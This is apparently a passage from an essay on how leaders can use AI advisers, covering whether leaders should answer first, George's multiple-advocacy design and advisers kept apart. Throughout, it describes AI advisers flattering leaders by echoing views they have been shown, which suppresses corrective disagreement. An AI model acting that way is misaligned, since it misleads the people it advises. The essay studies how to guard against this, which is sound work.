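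Asking leaders to answer first is risky for a different reason. See and colleagues suggest that powerful people might be more open to advice if they got it before forming a judgment, because they would not yet feel confident in one, and that committing publicly to an answer might make matters worse. They did not test either idea, and no experiment has compared the two orders among people with power. The cadets and the executives both answered first. The cadets mostly ignored the advice, while the executives followed ChatGPT and made worse forecasts.

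A leader's first forecast, written down before seeing the AI's, is still useful as a record. Staff can later check how often the leader changed it because of the AI and whether the changes were improvements. The leader should not share it with the public or with the AI, which might repeat it, as the physicians' chatbot seems to have done.

### The case for each option

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, proposed a version of this design for human advisers in 1972, in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*. He thought that presidents made poor decisions when their advisers settled disagreements among themselves and brought a single recommendation. He wanted advisers to argue for competing options in front of the president instead. This required that the advocates have roughly equal skill, information and influence, that the president take part, and that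 there be enough time for debate. He also wanted an official to act as custodian of the process, strengthening the weaker side and bringing in missing views. That official should not argue for a policy, because an advocate can't oversee the debate fairly.

His evidence came from historical cases, not experiments, so it is open to the same doubts as the evidence on intelligence estimates. I. M. Destler, another foreign policy scholar, replied in the same journal that the method had limits and drawbacks.

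AI could easily meet some of George's conditions. It can write a strong case in minutes for a department with few analysts. But George's advocates had their own information and believed in their positions. If one model writes every case, all the cases rely on the same information and share the same gaps, and no rival will point out an option the model has overlooked. The leader also still has to take part, and AI can't do that for them.

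Experiments on presenting opposing cases have had mixed results. People judged house prices better with evidence on every option, but two opposed arguments did not help fact-checkers. In the Bayreuth experiment, the same chatbot could argue successfully for either fund, so a persuasive case for one option is weak evidence that it is the best. Two equally persuasive cases may leave leaders no closer to a decision. That is acceptable if the choice depends on their values, but a poor result if it depends on a fact that the AI knows. When a decision depends on both, an adviser could give its verdict on the facts and a case for each option.

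### Advisers kept apart

In the fourth design, two or more advisers work on a question without seeing each other's answers or the leader's opinion. This removes the most direct cause of flattery, since an adviser can't echo a view it hasn't been shown. In the 100-case example, hiding the leader's answer restores the 15 disagreements that flattery had suppressed, 10 of which would have corrected an error.

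When separate advisers disagree, a leader who tends to defer to them also has a reason to stop and think. The confirmation tree uses disagreement in this way, though it worked less well when people and the AI made the same errors. Several AIs may share errors too, because developers train them on much of the same text. A leader might mistake agreement among five similar models for agreement among five independent experts. *More Isn't Always Better*, in which people made 50 predictions with advice from a panel of AIs, measured whether participants felt pressure to go along with the panel. The executives' forecasts improved after they talked to peers, which is modest evidence for keeping people among the advisers.

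The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects that AI could either challenge leaders' assumptions in a security crisis or worsen groupthink. Which happens may depend on whether staff ask the AI before or after they learn the leader's view. An aide who asks "What are the risks of the blockade that the president favours?" has told the AI what the president wants. George's custodian could write neutral questions, send them to each adviser separately and deliver the answers unedited.

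Keeping a leader's opinion from an AI adviser is easier for a mayor with private doubts than for a president. Even if staff never mention the president's opinion, the model may have learned it from years of speeches or may find it in that morning's news.
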